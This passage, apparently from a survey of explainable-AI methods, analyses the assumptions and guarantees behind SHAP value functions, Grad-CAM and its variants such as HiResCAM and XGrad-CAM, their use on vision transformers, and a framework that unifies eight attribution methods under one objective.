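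They tested each case. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear score with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, and setting the feature to its average lowers the score by exactly that amount.

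The gene test is more informative because the right answer didn't come from either formula. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. They also found that the interventional values reflected the correlations better with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. A biologist could therefore change the model instead of the value function.

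Others have proposed compromises. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the features causally influence one another, and gives zero only to a feature that affects the prediction neither directly nor through other features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) requires a zero only if the feature affects neither the model nor the data distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed Baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown features from a single baseline input, and proved that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms about the model $f$ itself. This closes the gap between $v$ and $f$, but somebody still has to choose the baseline, and they concede that sometimes no choice is compelling.

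The choice between the observational and interventional versions is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard, but Günther and colleagues report that practitioners mainly use the interventional one. The interventional version has a clear advantage for anyone who wants to know what a model does with its inputs, because it always gives zero to features the model ignores. However, the values it gives to other features may reflect the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur.

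### Where SHAP recovers the model

For one class of models, the interventional values reveal a good deal more. A *generalized additive model* is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, where each function can have any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that for such a model

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(X_i)\bigr].$$

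This is because fixing feature $i$ changes only its own term in the sum, so it adds the same amount in every ordering. Plotting a feature's SHAP values for many inputs therefore traces out its function, up to a constant, even when the features are strongly correlated. For the observational function, the result needs independent features. In the copied-feature example, $f=x_1$ is additive, but $x_1$ gets only half of what it should. Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the result with the standard software, using an additive model trained on census data about travel. The Kernel SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on its true curve, including the jumps.

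LIME would blur those jumps because it averages over a bin or a window, but SHAP has no such window. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the model returns 1 for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives 0.5 at both $x=0.1$ and $x=0.9$. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that a Shapley value doesn't depend on how the model behaves near the input, so a user can't tell from it whether a small change would flip the output.

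Once features interact, the values no longer determine the model. Any function can be written as a sum of single-feature terms, pair terms $f_{ij}$, triple terms $f_{ijk}$ and so on, and the Shapley value splits each term equally among the features in it:

$$\phi_i=f_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\tfrac13\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots+\tfrac1d f_{1\ldots d}$$

For the earlier features $A$ and $B$, each +1 or −1, the models $AB$ and $(A+B)/2$ have the same SHAP values at (1, 1). Both models return 1 there, both have an average output of 0, and SHAP gives each feature 0.5. But changing $A$ to −1 lowers $AB$ to −1 and $(A+B)/2$ only to 0, so the output and exact Shapley values at (1, 1) are not enough to predict the effect of that change. A Shapley value of zero is also ambiguous, because a feature may take part in several interactions whose shares cancel. Günther and colleagues cite an impossibility theorem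 by Bilodeau and colleagues that generalises this kind of ambiguity to all complete and linear attribution methods. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, though informative for shallow ones.

One remedy is to report the interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which assign numbers to groups of up to $n$ features and recover any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ of them. The explanation grows quickly with $n$. For ten features, it has 55 numbers if it includes pairs and 1,023 if it includes every group. Larger interactions are also hard to estimate. On an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect the presence of a seven-way one, even with up to a million samples. A random forest they trained to predict income relied on interactions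 of very high order.

### Relevant features with a value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that for some classifiers an irrelevant feature gets a larger exact Shapley value than a relevant one. They define relevance using rules that are sufficient for the output, much like an anchor with a precision of 100 per cent. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one such rule that would stop being sufficient if any condition were removed. Otherwise it is *irrelevant*.

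A small model reproduces the problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it returns 0 if $x_2=1$ and 4 if $x_2=0$. At the input (1, 1), $x_1=1$ alone guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5, so the two Shapley values must add up to $1-1.5=-0.5$. If $x_1$ is fixed first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1, and fixing $x_2$ then changes nothing. If $x_2$ is fixed first, the expected output falls to 0.5, and fixing $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore $(-0.5+0.5)/2=0$, and that of $x_2$ is $(0-1)/2=-0.5$.

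Because the features are independent, choosing between the observational and interventional functions cannot fix this. The values are badly misleading for a user who wants to know which facts guarantee the output. But the model does use $x_2$, and knowing only that $x_2=1$ lowers the expected output, so −0.5 is a correct average of contributions. The example shows that a larger Shapley value does not always mean a more important feature, but it does not contradict the uniqueness theorem.

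Marques-Silva's group has argued for the stronger conclusion. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports its own rejection in 2023 by NeurIPS, the conference that had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, and recommends that readers look up the public reviews. The group has since worked on alternatives, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) cites two of the group's papers on them, *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* and *Towards trustable SHAP scores*.

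### Exact values can be out of reach

Applying the formula directly means evaluating $v$ for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. For some models, the Shapley values can be computed faster. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor.

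One half of the proof follows from completeness: subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the output leaves the average output. For the other half, with features that are 0 or 1, Van den Broeck and colleagues raise the probability that each feature has the value it takes in the explained input, then recompute the average output. Repeating this with several different increases gives a system of linear equations. Solving it gives the total of $v(S)$ over all sets of each size, and the Shapley values can be computed from these totals alone.

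The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, so their exact Shapley values are too. Van den Broeck and colleagues mention a contemporaneous paper by Arenas and colleagues that proved a similar positive result for certain logical circuits with independent binary features. Computing exact Shapley values is *#P-hard* for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. Even a simple model that people find easy to read, such as logistic regression, may therefore have Shapley values that are hard to compute.

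The observational function is even harder to compute when features are not assumed to be independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its values is #P-hard, even for trivial classifiers, if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, where they are independent only given a single hidden cause. It is also #P-hard if the training data serve as the distribution. Because of this second result, the algorithm for decision trees that Lundberg and others published in 2020 cannot be repaired to be both fast and exact unless #P-hard problems can be solved quickly.

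Most software therefore estimates the values, typically from a sample of feature sets. The observational function adds another source of error because the distributions it requires are usually unknown. In simulations with a linear model, Chen and colleagues found that estimates based on this function converged more slowly as features became more correlated.

The resulting error varies widely. Estimates were nearly perfect for Bordt and von Luxburg's additive model, which is an easy case because a feature adds the same amount whichever sets the software samples. However, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) cites experiments by Huang and Marques-Silva that suggest little to no correlation between exact Shapley values and SHAP's output.

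## Grad-CAM: a heatmap with no stated target

An estimated Shapley value can be compared with the exact value, but a Grad-CAM heatmap has no such reference. Selvaraju and colleagues defined the heatmap by the steps that produce it, so nobody can measure a heatmap's error without first deciding what the correct heatmap would be.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image or the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is a *feature map*, which in a late layer may pick out something as specific as a snout or a wheel.

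Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to best balance recognising what is in the image with keeping track of where it is. For a chosen class $c$ with raw score $y^c$ (before the network converts scores to probabilities), Grad-CAM works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$, and average it over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map:

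$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

2. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
3. Set negative values to zero, which gives $L^c=\max\bigl(0,\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\bigr)$.
4. Enlarge this small grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

All this takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, whereas LIME needs hundreds or thousands of forward passes.

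Selvaraju and colleagues gave reasons for some of Grad-CAM's steps, but they did not define an error that the heatmap minimises. They described the weight as a partial linearisation of the later layers, meaning that it treats the score as a straight-line function of the maps. They also found that maps with the negative values left in sometimes spilled over onto other objects and located the target less well. LIME minimises a squared error and SHAP satisfies a list of axioms, so a theorem about either can start from a stated target. Grad-CAM has no such target, so the property $P$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the general form of a guarantee are undefined for it.

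Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, objected that nobody had explained why Grad-CAM should use the average gradient as the weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the whole family of CAM methods as reliant on heuristics. One framework gives eight explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, a common objective, but it does not include Grad-CAM.

### The networks for which the heatmap adds up

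For one group of networks, Grad-CAM does have a precise meaning. These networks average each of the last feature maps down to a single number, a step called *global average pooling*, and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Leaving aside a constant, the score is

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The bracket on the right gives one number for each cell, and the average of these numbers is the score. *Class Activation Mapping* (CAM), the 2016 method that Grad-CAM generalises, displays these numbers. Grad-CAM produces the same picture because the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of map $k$, so its average is also $w_k^c/Z$. The factor $1/Z$ disappears when the software rescales the heatmap for display. Setting negative values to zero does lose information, so the displayed map shows the cells that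 raise the score but no longer adds up to it.

ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all have this structure. VGG-16 doesn't, because it passes its feature maps through three fully connected layers, in which every unit gives each cell its own weight. Applying CAM to VGG-16 requires replacing those layers and retraining, which raised the classification error from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM runs on the original network. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes this as the change from a special architectural property to a practical post-hoc tool. But outside the special architecture, the heatmap no longer has to correspond to the terms of the score.

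### What the average loses

A tiny example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the last layer has a single 2 × 2 feature map $A$, and the score is the sum of its cells multiplied by the weights in $W$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is $3-1=2$. The gradient of the score is $W$, whose average is $(3-1-1-1)/4=0$. Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the map by zero and returns a blank heatmap, although the top-left cell adds 3 to the score. Multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell gives

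$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which sums to the score.

The average can also make a cell look helpful when it lowers the score. If the top-left weight is 4, the average gradient is 0.25, and the heatmap highlights the top-left and bottom-right cells equally, even though the top-left cell adds 4 to the score and the bottom-right cell subtracts 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature map by its gradient, cell by cell, and adds up the results over all the maps. They proved that each cell's value in the heatmap is exactly its contribution to the score for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, provided HiResCAM is applied to the last convolutional layer. In such a network the score is $w\cdot A+b$, where $A$ contains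 the feature maps and $w$ has a separate weight for every cell of every map. The gradient is therefore $w$, and the products are the terms that the network adds up. This is a full guarantee because the model class and the property are both specified and the error is zero.

HiResCAM explains only the final step of the computation. Draelos and Carin compare such a network to a feature extractor followed by a linear regression, and the regression is the part HiResCAM explains. A doctor could learn that one cell of the heatmap added 3 to the pneumonia score without learning what the convolutions had detected there.

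Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They also knew of no class-specific, gradient-based explainer that provably highlights only the locations the network used, for any convolutional network.

To measure how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact terms, they modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. On a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the average distance between Grad-CAM's heatmap and the exact one ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every object, because the reference was HiResCAM's own formula. If they had kept the pooling, the two methods would have given identical heatmaps at the last layer, so these distances are not evidence against Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet.

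Draelos and Carin show this discrepancy in chest scans in which a network had detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might reject a model that had used the correct region. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Highlights where the model cannot see

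One can test a heatmap without knowing the right answer everywhere if the right answer is certainly zero in some region. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network with such a region. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. Neighbouring filters overlap, so much of the lower image can still influence the upper rows of the map, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24 per cent of its area, cannot affect the output.

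The network still classified images reasonably well after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top prediction was correct 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the block.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. The first set consists of collages of two ImageNet photographs, and the second of pictures from an image generator prompted to show one animal stacked on top of another. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the invisible strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct heatmap scores 0, and a uniformly bright one would score about 49%, since the strip covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

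| Method | How it weights a feature map | Collages | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting strongly active cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image after masking it with the map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
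| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0 | 0 |

Every method in the table except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight. If a filter for fur gets a positive weight because of the visible animal, the same weight applies to its responses on the invisible animal, so the heatmap highlights that animal too. It makes little difference whether the weight comes from gradients or from removing maps and measuring the change in score. Eigen-CAM scored above 50 on both sets, worse than a uniform heatmap. Grad-CAM's scores had a standard deviation of 13.4 on the collages, so some of its heatmaps were far more misleading than average.

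Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a smaller network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the map. If the network has more than 20 filters and random weights, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the half that the network ignores. This theorem is weaker than it may sound, because random weights make the sum at each cell as likely to be negative as positive, and setting the negative sums to zero makes the average positive. Since the theorem describes an untrained network, the evidence that matters for practice comes from the experiment on the trained network. No equivalent experiment exists for an ordinary ResNet, because global average pooling gives every cell of a map the same weight and leaves no way to block only some of them.

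Grad-CAM passes the well-known randomization tests, in which a heatmap should change when someone scrambles the model's weights, and still fails here.

HiResCAM's heatmap, however, is blank over everything that corresponds to the nine blocked rows. That is 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent cannot affect the network's output. Pixels in the rest of the blank area can still change the output through the overlapping filters. HiResCAM assigns credit to cells of the last feature map, and enlarging that grid to the size of the image treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. Draelos and Carin proved that the decomposition is exact for cells, but no theorem extends this result to pixels.

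### Axioms that fix the totals

Fu and colleagues tried to give Grad-CAM a target by requiring two properties of its weights. *Sensitivity* means that each weighted feature map sums to the drop in the class score when that map is replaced with zeros. *Conservation* means that the whole heatmap, before negatives are set to zero, sums to the class score, much like completeness for SHAP. They then looked for weights that make the sum of the absolute violations of both properties small.

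For a network whose only non-linear steps set negative values to zero, they proved that the score equals the sum of all the gradient-times-activation products plus a term that comes from the constants in later layers. Ignoring that term and one that reflects interactions between the maps, they arrived at the weight

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

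an average of the gradient in which strongly active cells count more. The resulting method is XGrad-CAM. Fu and colleagues checked the neglected terms on 1,000 images and found them small in the last layers of five common networks but large in early layers, so the approximation is an empirical one that holds only late in the network.

On VGG-16, the new weights reduced Grad-CAM's relative error on the sensitivity axiom from 0.313 to 0.085 and on the conservation axiom from 0.303 to 0.051. The paper's version of Ablation-CAM, which directly measures the effect of removing each map, had no sensitivity error but took about 35 times as long.

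Yet both axioms constrain only totals. In the 2 × 2 example, XGrad-CAM's weight is $(3-1)/2=1$, so its heatmap is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is 2, which equals both the score and the drop in the score when the only map is removed. Both axioms hold exactly, yet the heatmap shows the bottom-right cell as supporting the class when it lowers the score. This can happen because the axioms constrain only totals, while the method's whole output is a set of locations. The example is consistent with the results for the blocked network, where XGrad-CAM was no better than Grad-CAM at avoiding the invisible strip.

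The ranking changed again in other tests. Fu and colleagues masked the most highlighted fifth of each image and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Grad-CAM++ caused the largest average drop, 49.4 per cent, compared with 49.1 for XGrad-CAM and 46.9 for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM++ violated both axioms by a wide margin. Five people also looked at visualisations of images with two kinds of object and tried to tell which kind each visualisation was meant to highlight. They were right about 31 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM++ and about 71 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM.

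*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* instead derives Grad-CAM and HiResCAM from Shapley values, using a first-order Taylor approximation that replaces the network with a linear function near the current activations. For a linear function, a cell's Shapley value relative to zero is its gradient times its activation. This gives the heatmaps a target, but the derivation is only as accurate as the linear approximation. Draelos and Carin had already proved the case where the remaining layers are linear.

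### Boxes drawn by people

Because these methods have no stated target, researchers have often borrowed one from object detection. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15 per cent of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared that box with the ones people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs. For VGG-16's top prediction, Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.5 per cent, compared with 57.2 for CAM on the retrained network and 61.1 for an older method based on pixel gradients. In a second test, the *pointing game*, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the named object.

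Like the survey of animal heatmaps that Stefanowski describes, these scores measure agreement with people rather than fidelity, because the model may recognise an object from other parts of the image. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that identifies trains by the tracks. A faithful heatmap would highlight the tracks and miss the box around the train, while a heatmap that outlined the train without using the model would get a perfect score.

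Draelos and Carin's results show that methods can rank in opposite orders on the two criteria. They measured the overlap between heatmaps and hand-drawn outlines as the shared area divided by the combined area. On the modified ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8 per cent and HiResCAM 29.1, although HiResCAM was exact for that network and Grad-CAM was not. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM scored 29.4 and HiResCAM 28.9. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to 42 crowd workers, who for most kinds of object judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, the workers judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80 per cent of cases and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. Grad-CAM averages the gradient, which spreads the highlight over more of the object, so the heatmap matches the outline better but explains the score less accurately.

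We can still learn something about a *model* from overlap if the heatmap is known to be exact. Draelos and Carin take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that their networks relied partly on background. That is plausible, but a network that recognised dogs by their faces alone would also have a low overlap, since a face covers only a small part of the dog's outline.

### Vision transformers

The proofs for CAM and HiResCAM depend on a convolutional structure that many newer image models lack. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a *token*. Its layers mix information between tokens, and a standard version predicts the class from an extra *class token* that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the usual adaptation of Grad-CAM, which treats the patch tokens as if they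 were cells of a feature map.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identify six places within each layer from which one could take the "feature maps". One can then weight these maps with gradients averaged over the patch tokens or with gradients from the class token. For ViT-B/16, a common model with 12 layers, these choices give $6\times12\times2=144$ combinations. Wall and colleagues computed heatmaps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. One photograph can't show which choice is best, and they don't claim it does, but the differences show that "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can refer to several different explanations.

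The last layer is the natural choice for a convolutional network but a particularly poor one here. After the final mixing step, only the class token affects the score, so the gradients for the patch tokens are zero and a heatmap weighted by them can be nearly blank. HiResCAM's exact decomposition would not help at that point either, because it would attribute the whole score to the class token and none of it to the image patches.

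*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested Grad-CAM at the last layer of a small vision transformer trained on images of semiconductor wafers. The test deletes the most highlighted parts of the image first and tracks the model's score, so a lower result is better. Grad-CAM got 0.492, no better than the 0.480 for a random ordering. Attention rollout, which traces how tokens mix through all the layers, got 0.221 on the same model. Grad-CAM scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on convolutional networks in the same study, so the transformer may not be the whole reason for its poor result.

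Researchers seldom say which version of Grad-CAM they ran. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers from a few major computer-vision and machine-learning venues that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and another 13 cited no source for the method. Only 26 justified adapting the method to transformers or referred to earlier work that had explicitly done so. For most of the others, a reader can't tell which of the many possible heatmaps the paper shows, let alone check whether it is faithful.

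## Eight explainers under one objective

Grad-CAM has no stated target, and LIME and SHAP have different ones. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) tried to remove this difficulty in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by arguing that eight popular explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all minimise an error of the same general form. If they are right, a theorem about that error would cover all eight, and their explanations would differ only because of a few explicit choices.

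### Local function approximation

Han and colleagues call the common objective *local function approximation*. The explainer makes altered copies of the input $x_0$ by combining it with random noise $\xi$, then picks the simple function $g$ that best imitates the model $f$ on those copies:

$$g^*=\underset{g\in\mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains simple functions, which are linear for all eight explainers. The noise distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ determines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on one copy. The loss is valid only if an expected loss of zero means that $f$ and $g$ agree on every copy.

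LIME already had an objective like this, but the objective also covers explainers that nobody designed as surrogates, starting with four that use gradients. *Vanilla Gradients* reports the gradient at the input, and *Gradient × Input* multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) after finding that an image network's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they expected a local average to be more meaningful.

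*Integrated Gradients*, which already came up in connection with LIME's image explanations, is the work of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. With $x'$ for the baseline, feature $i$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid a weakness of plain gradients. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 integrates the gradient from 0 to 2, which includes the part where the output rises, so it gives the feature an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which is completeness with a single baseline input $x'$.

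The other four explainers, LIME, Kernel SHAP, C-LIME and *occlusion*, alter the input and look at the model's outputs. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of removing them. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) contains an early example that uses patches of an image as the features, and Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps of this kind.

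Han and colleagues bring in the gradient explainers with a *gradient-matching* loss, the squared distance between the gradients of $f$ and $g$ at a copy. A linear function's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same everywhere. The list with the smallest average squared distance to the model's gradients is their mean, so the fit returns the model's average gradient over the copies. With Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad, and as the noise shrinks to zero it becomes Vanilla Gradients.

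For Integrated Gradients, the copies are the input multiplied by a random fraction between 0 and 1. The loss uses gradients with respect to the noise, so the chain rule multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value. The average is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. All features in a copy must share the same fraction, because otherwise the copies leave the formula's straight path from the baseline to the input. If the fractions are all close to 1, the result is Gradient × Input.

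### One product, three answers

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ shows how much these choices matter. Take the input (2, 1), where the output is 2, and the baseline (0, 0).

| Explainer | Altered copies | What $g$ has to match | Attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Gaussian noise shrinking to zero | Gradients | 1 and 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients | 1 and 2 |
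| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs | 1 and 2 |
| Gradient × Input | Input scaled by a fraction near 1 | Gradients | 2 and 2 |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Falls in the output | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a fraction from 0 to 1 | Gradients | 1 and 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features removed, Shapley weighting | Outputs | 1 and 1 |
| LIME, with equal weighting | Random features removed | Outputs | 1 and 1 |

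The gradient of the product with respect to each feature is the other feature, which gives 1 and 2, and averaging the gradient over symmetric noise gives the same values. Removing either feature takes the output from 2 to 0, so occlusion gives 2 and 2. For SHAP, whichever feature comes second in the ordering adds the full 2, so each gets 1 on average. Integrated Gradients follows the path $(2\alpha,\alpha)$, where the gradient is $(\alpha,2\alpha)$. The gradient averages to (0.5, 1) along the path, and multiplying by the input gives 1 and 1.

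LIME's result comes from a poor fit. The model returns 2 when both features are present and 0 for the other three copies. The least-squares fit is $-0.5+z_1+z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ record which features are present, and it misses all four outputs by 0.5. Han and colleagues write their surrogates without a constant term, in which case least squares gives each feature a coefficient of 2/3.

Each answer is correct for its own objective. Someone deciding which feature to adjust slightly needs 1 and 2, because raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, twice the effect of raising $x_1$ by 0.1. Someone worried about a missing measurement needs 2 and 2, but these sum to 4, so they can't be shares of the output. Someone who wants to divide up the output needs 1 and 1.

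Even explainers that divide up the same total can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline to (1, 3). The Shapley formula gives each feature one half. They prefer Integrated Gradients for deep networks, partly because it needs far fewer runs of the model, but concede that choosing between the two is somewhat subjective.

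The product also shows that the unification is looser than it looks. A valid loss compares $g$ with the model's output, but occlusion's loss compares $g$ with the fall in that output. Occlusion therefore shares the form of the objective but approximates a different function. For the copy that keeps only $x_1$, occlusion's loss is zero even though its $g$ returns 2 and the model returns 0.

### The explainers left out

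Han and colleagues list several explainers that do not fit the objective, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through the network using rules that replace ordinary derivatives, so it can give different attributions to two networks that return the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this a failure of *implementation invariance*. Because its attributions can differ for the same function, DeepLIFT cannot be approximating that function.

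They exclude Grad-CAM for a different reason, which is that it uses gradients of the raw class scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) showed that adding the same function to every class's score can change these gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss or the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. But the same objection applies to Vanilla Gradients, one of the eight, when it is computed from a raw score. The objection also doesn't apply if the goal is to explain the score rather than the probability.

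A better reason is that Grad-CAM is not implementation invariant. Suppose a network averages each of its last feature maps, and an engineer shifts every map by one cell, wrapping around at the edges. The scores stay the same for every image, but Grad-CAM's heatmap moves. The heatmap therefore depends on more than the function $f$, so no choice of neighbourhood and loss in this framework could reproduce it.

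### The no-free-lunch theorem

Because the eight explainers share a form, Han and colleagues could prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* about all of them. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve. Under this theorem, if an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood, its loss reaches at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood.

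The proof uses the input, anywhere in the domain, where $g^*$ has its highest loss. Every function in $\mathcal{G}$ has a worst-case loss of at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, so $g^*$ has at least that loss at this input. The new neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from $x_0$ to this input.

In the product example, consider only the four copies with features present or absent. The function $-2+2z_1+2z_2$ has occlusion's weights and matches the model when at most one feature is missing, but it returns −2 instead of 0 when both are missing. No linear function $g$ can match the model on all four copies, because the sum $g(1,1)-g(1,0)-g(0,1)+g(0,0)$ is always zero, while the same sum for the model is 2. At least one of the four errors must therefore be 0.5 or more. The equally weighted fit achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.5 on every copy.

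However, the theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about, such as one that includes loan applicants with impossible incomes of minus ten million pounds. The theorem doesn't rule out an accurate explanation on a neighbourhood that the user has fixed in advance. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood.

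The theorem also concerns only the worst copy, whereas the eight explainers minimise an average. In the neighbourhood from the proof, the loss might be large only near the far end of the line, so the average could still be small. The argument also doesn't use the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an explainer must give up accuracy in one neighbourhood to gain it in another. The step function from the discussion of LIME's windows is better evidence of such a conflict, because the best line for it changes with the window.

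If the model belongs to the surrogate class, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous. For example, a linear surrogate can match a linear model on every input.

### Choosing by model recovery

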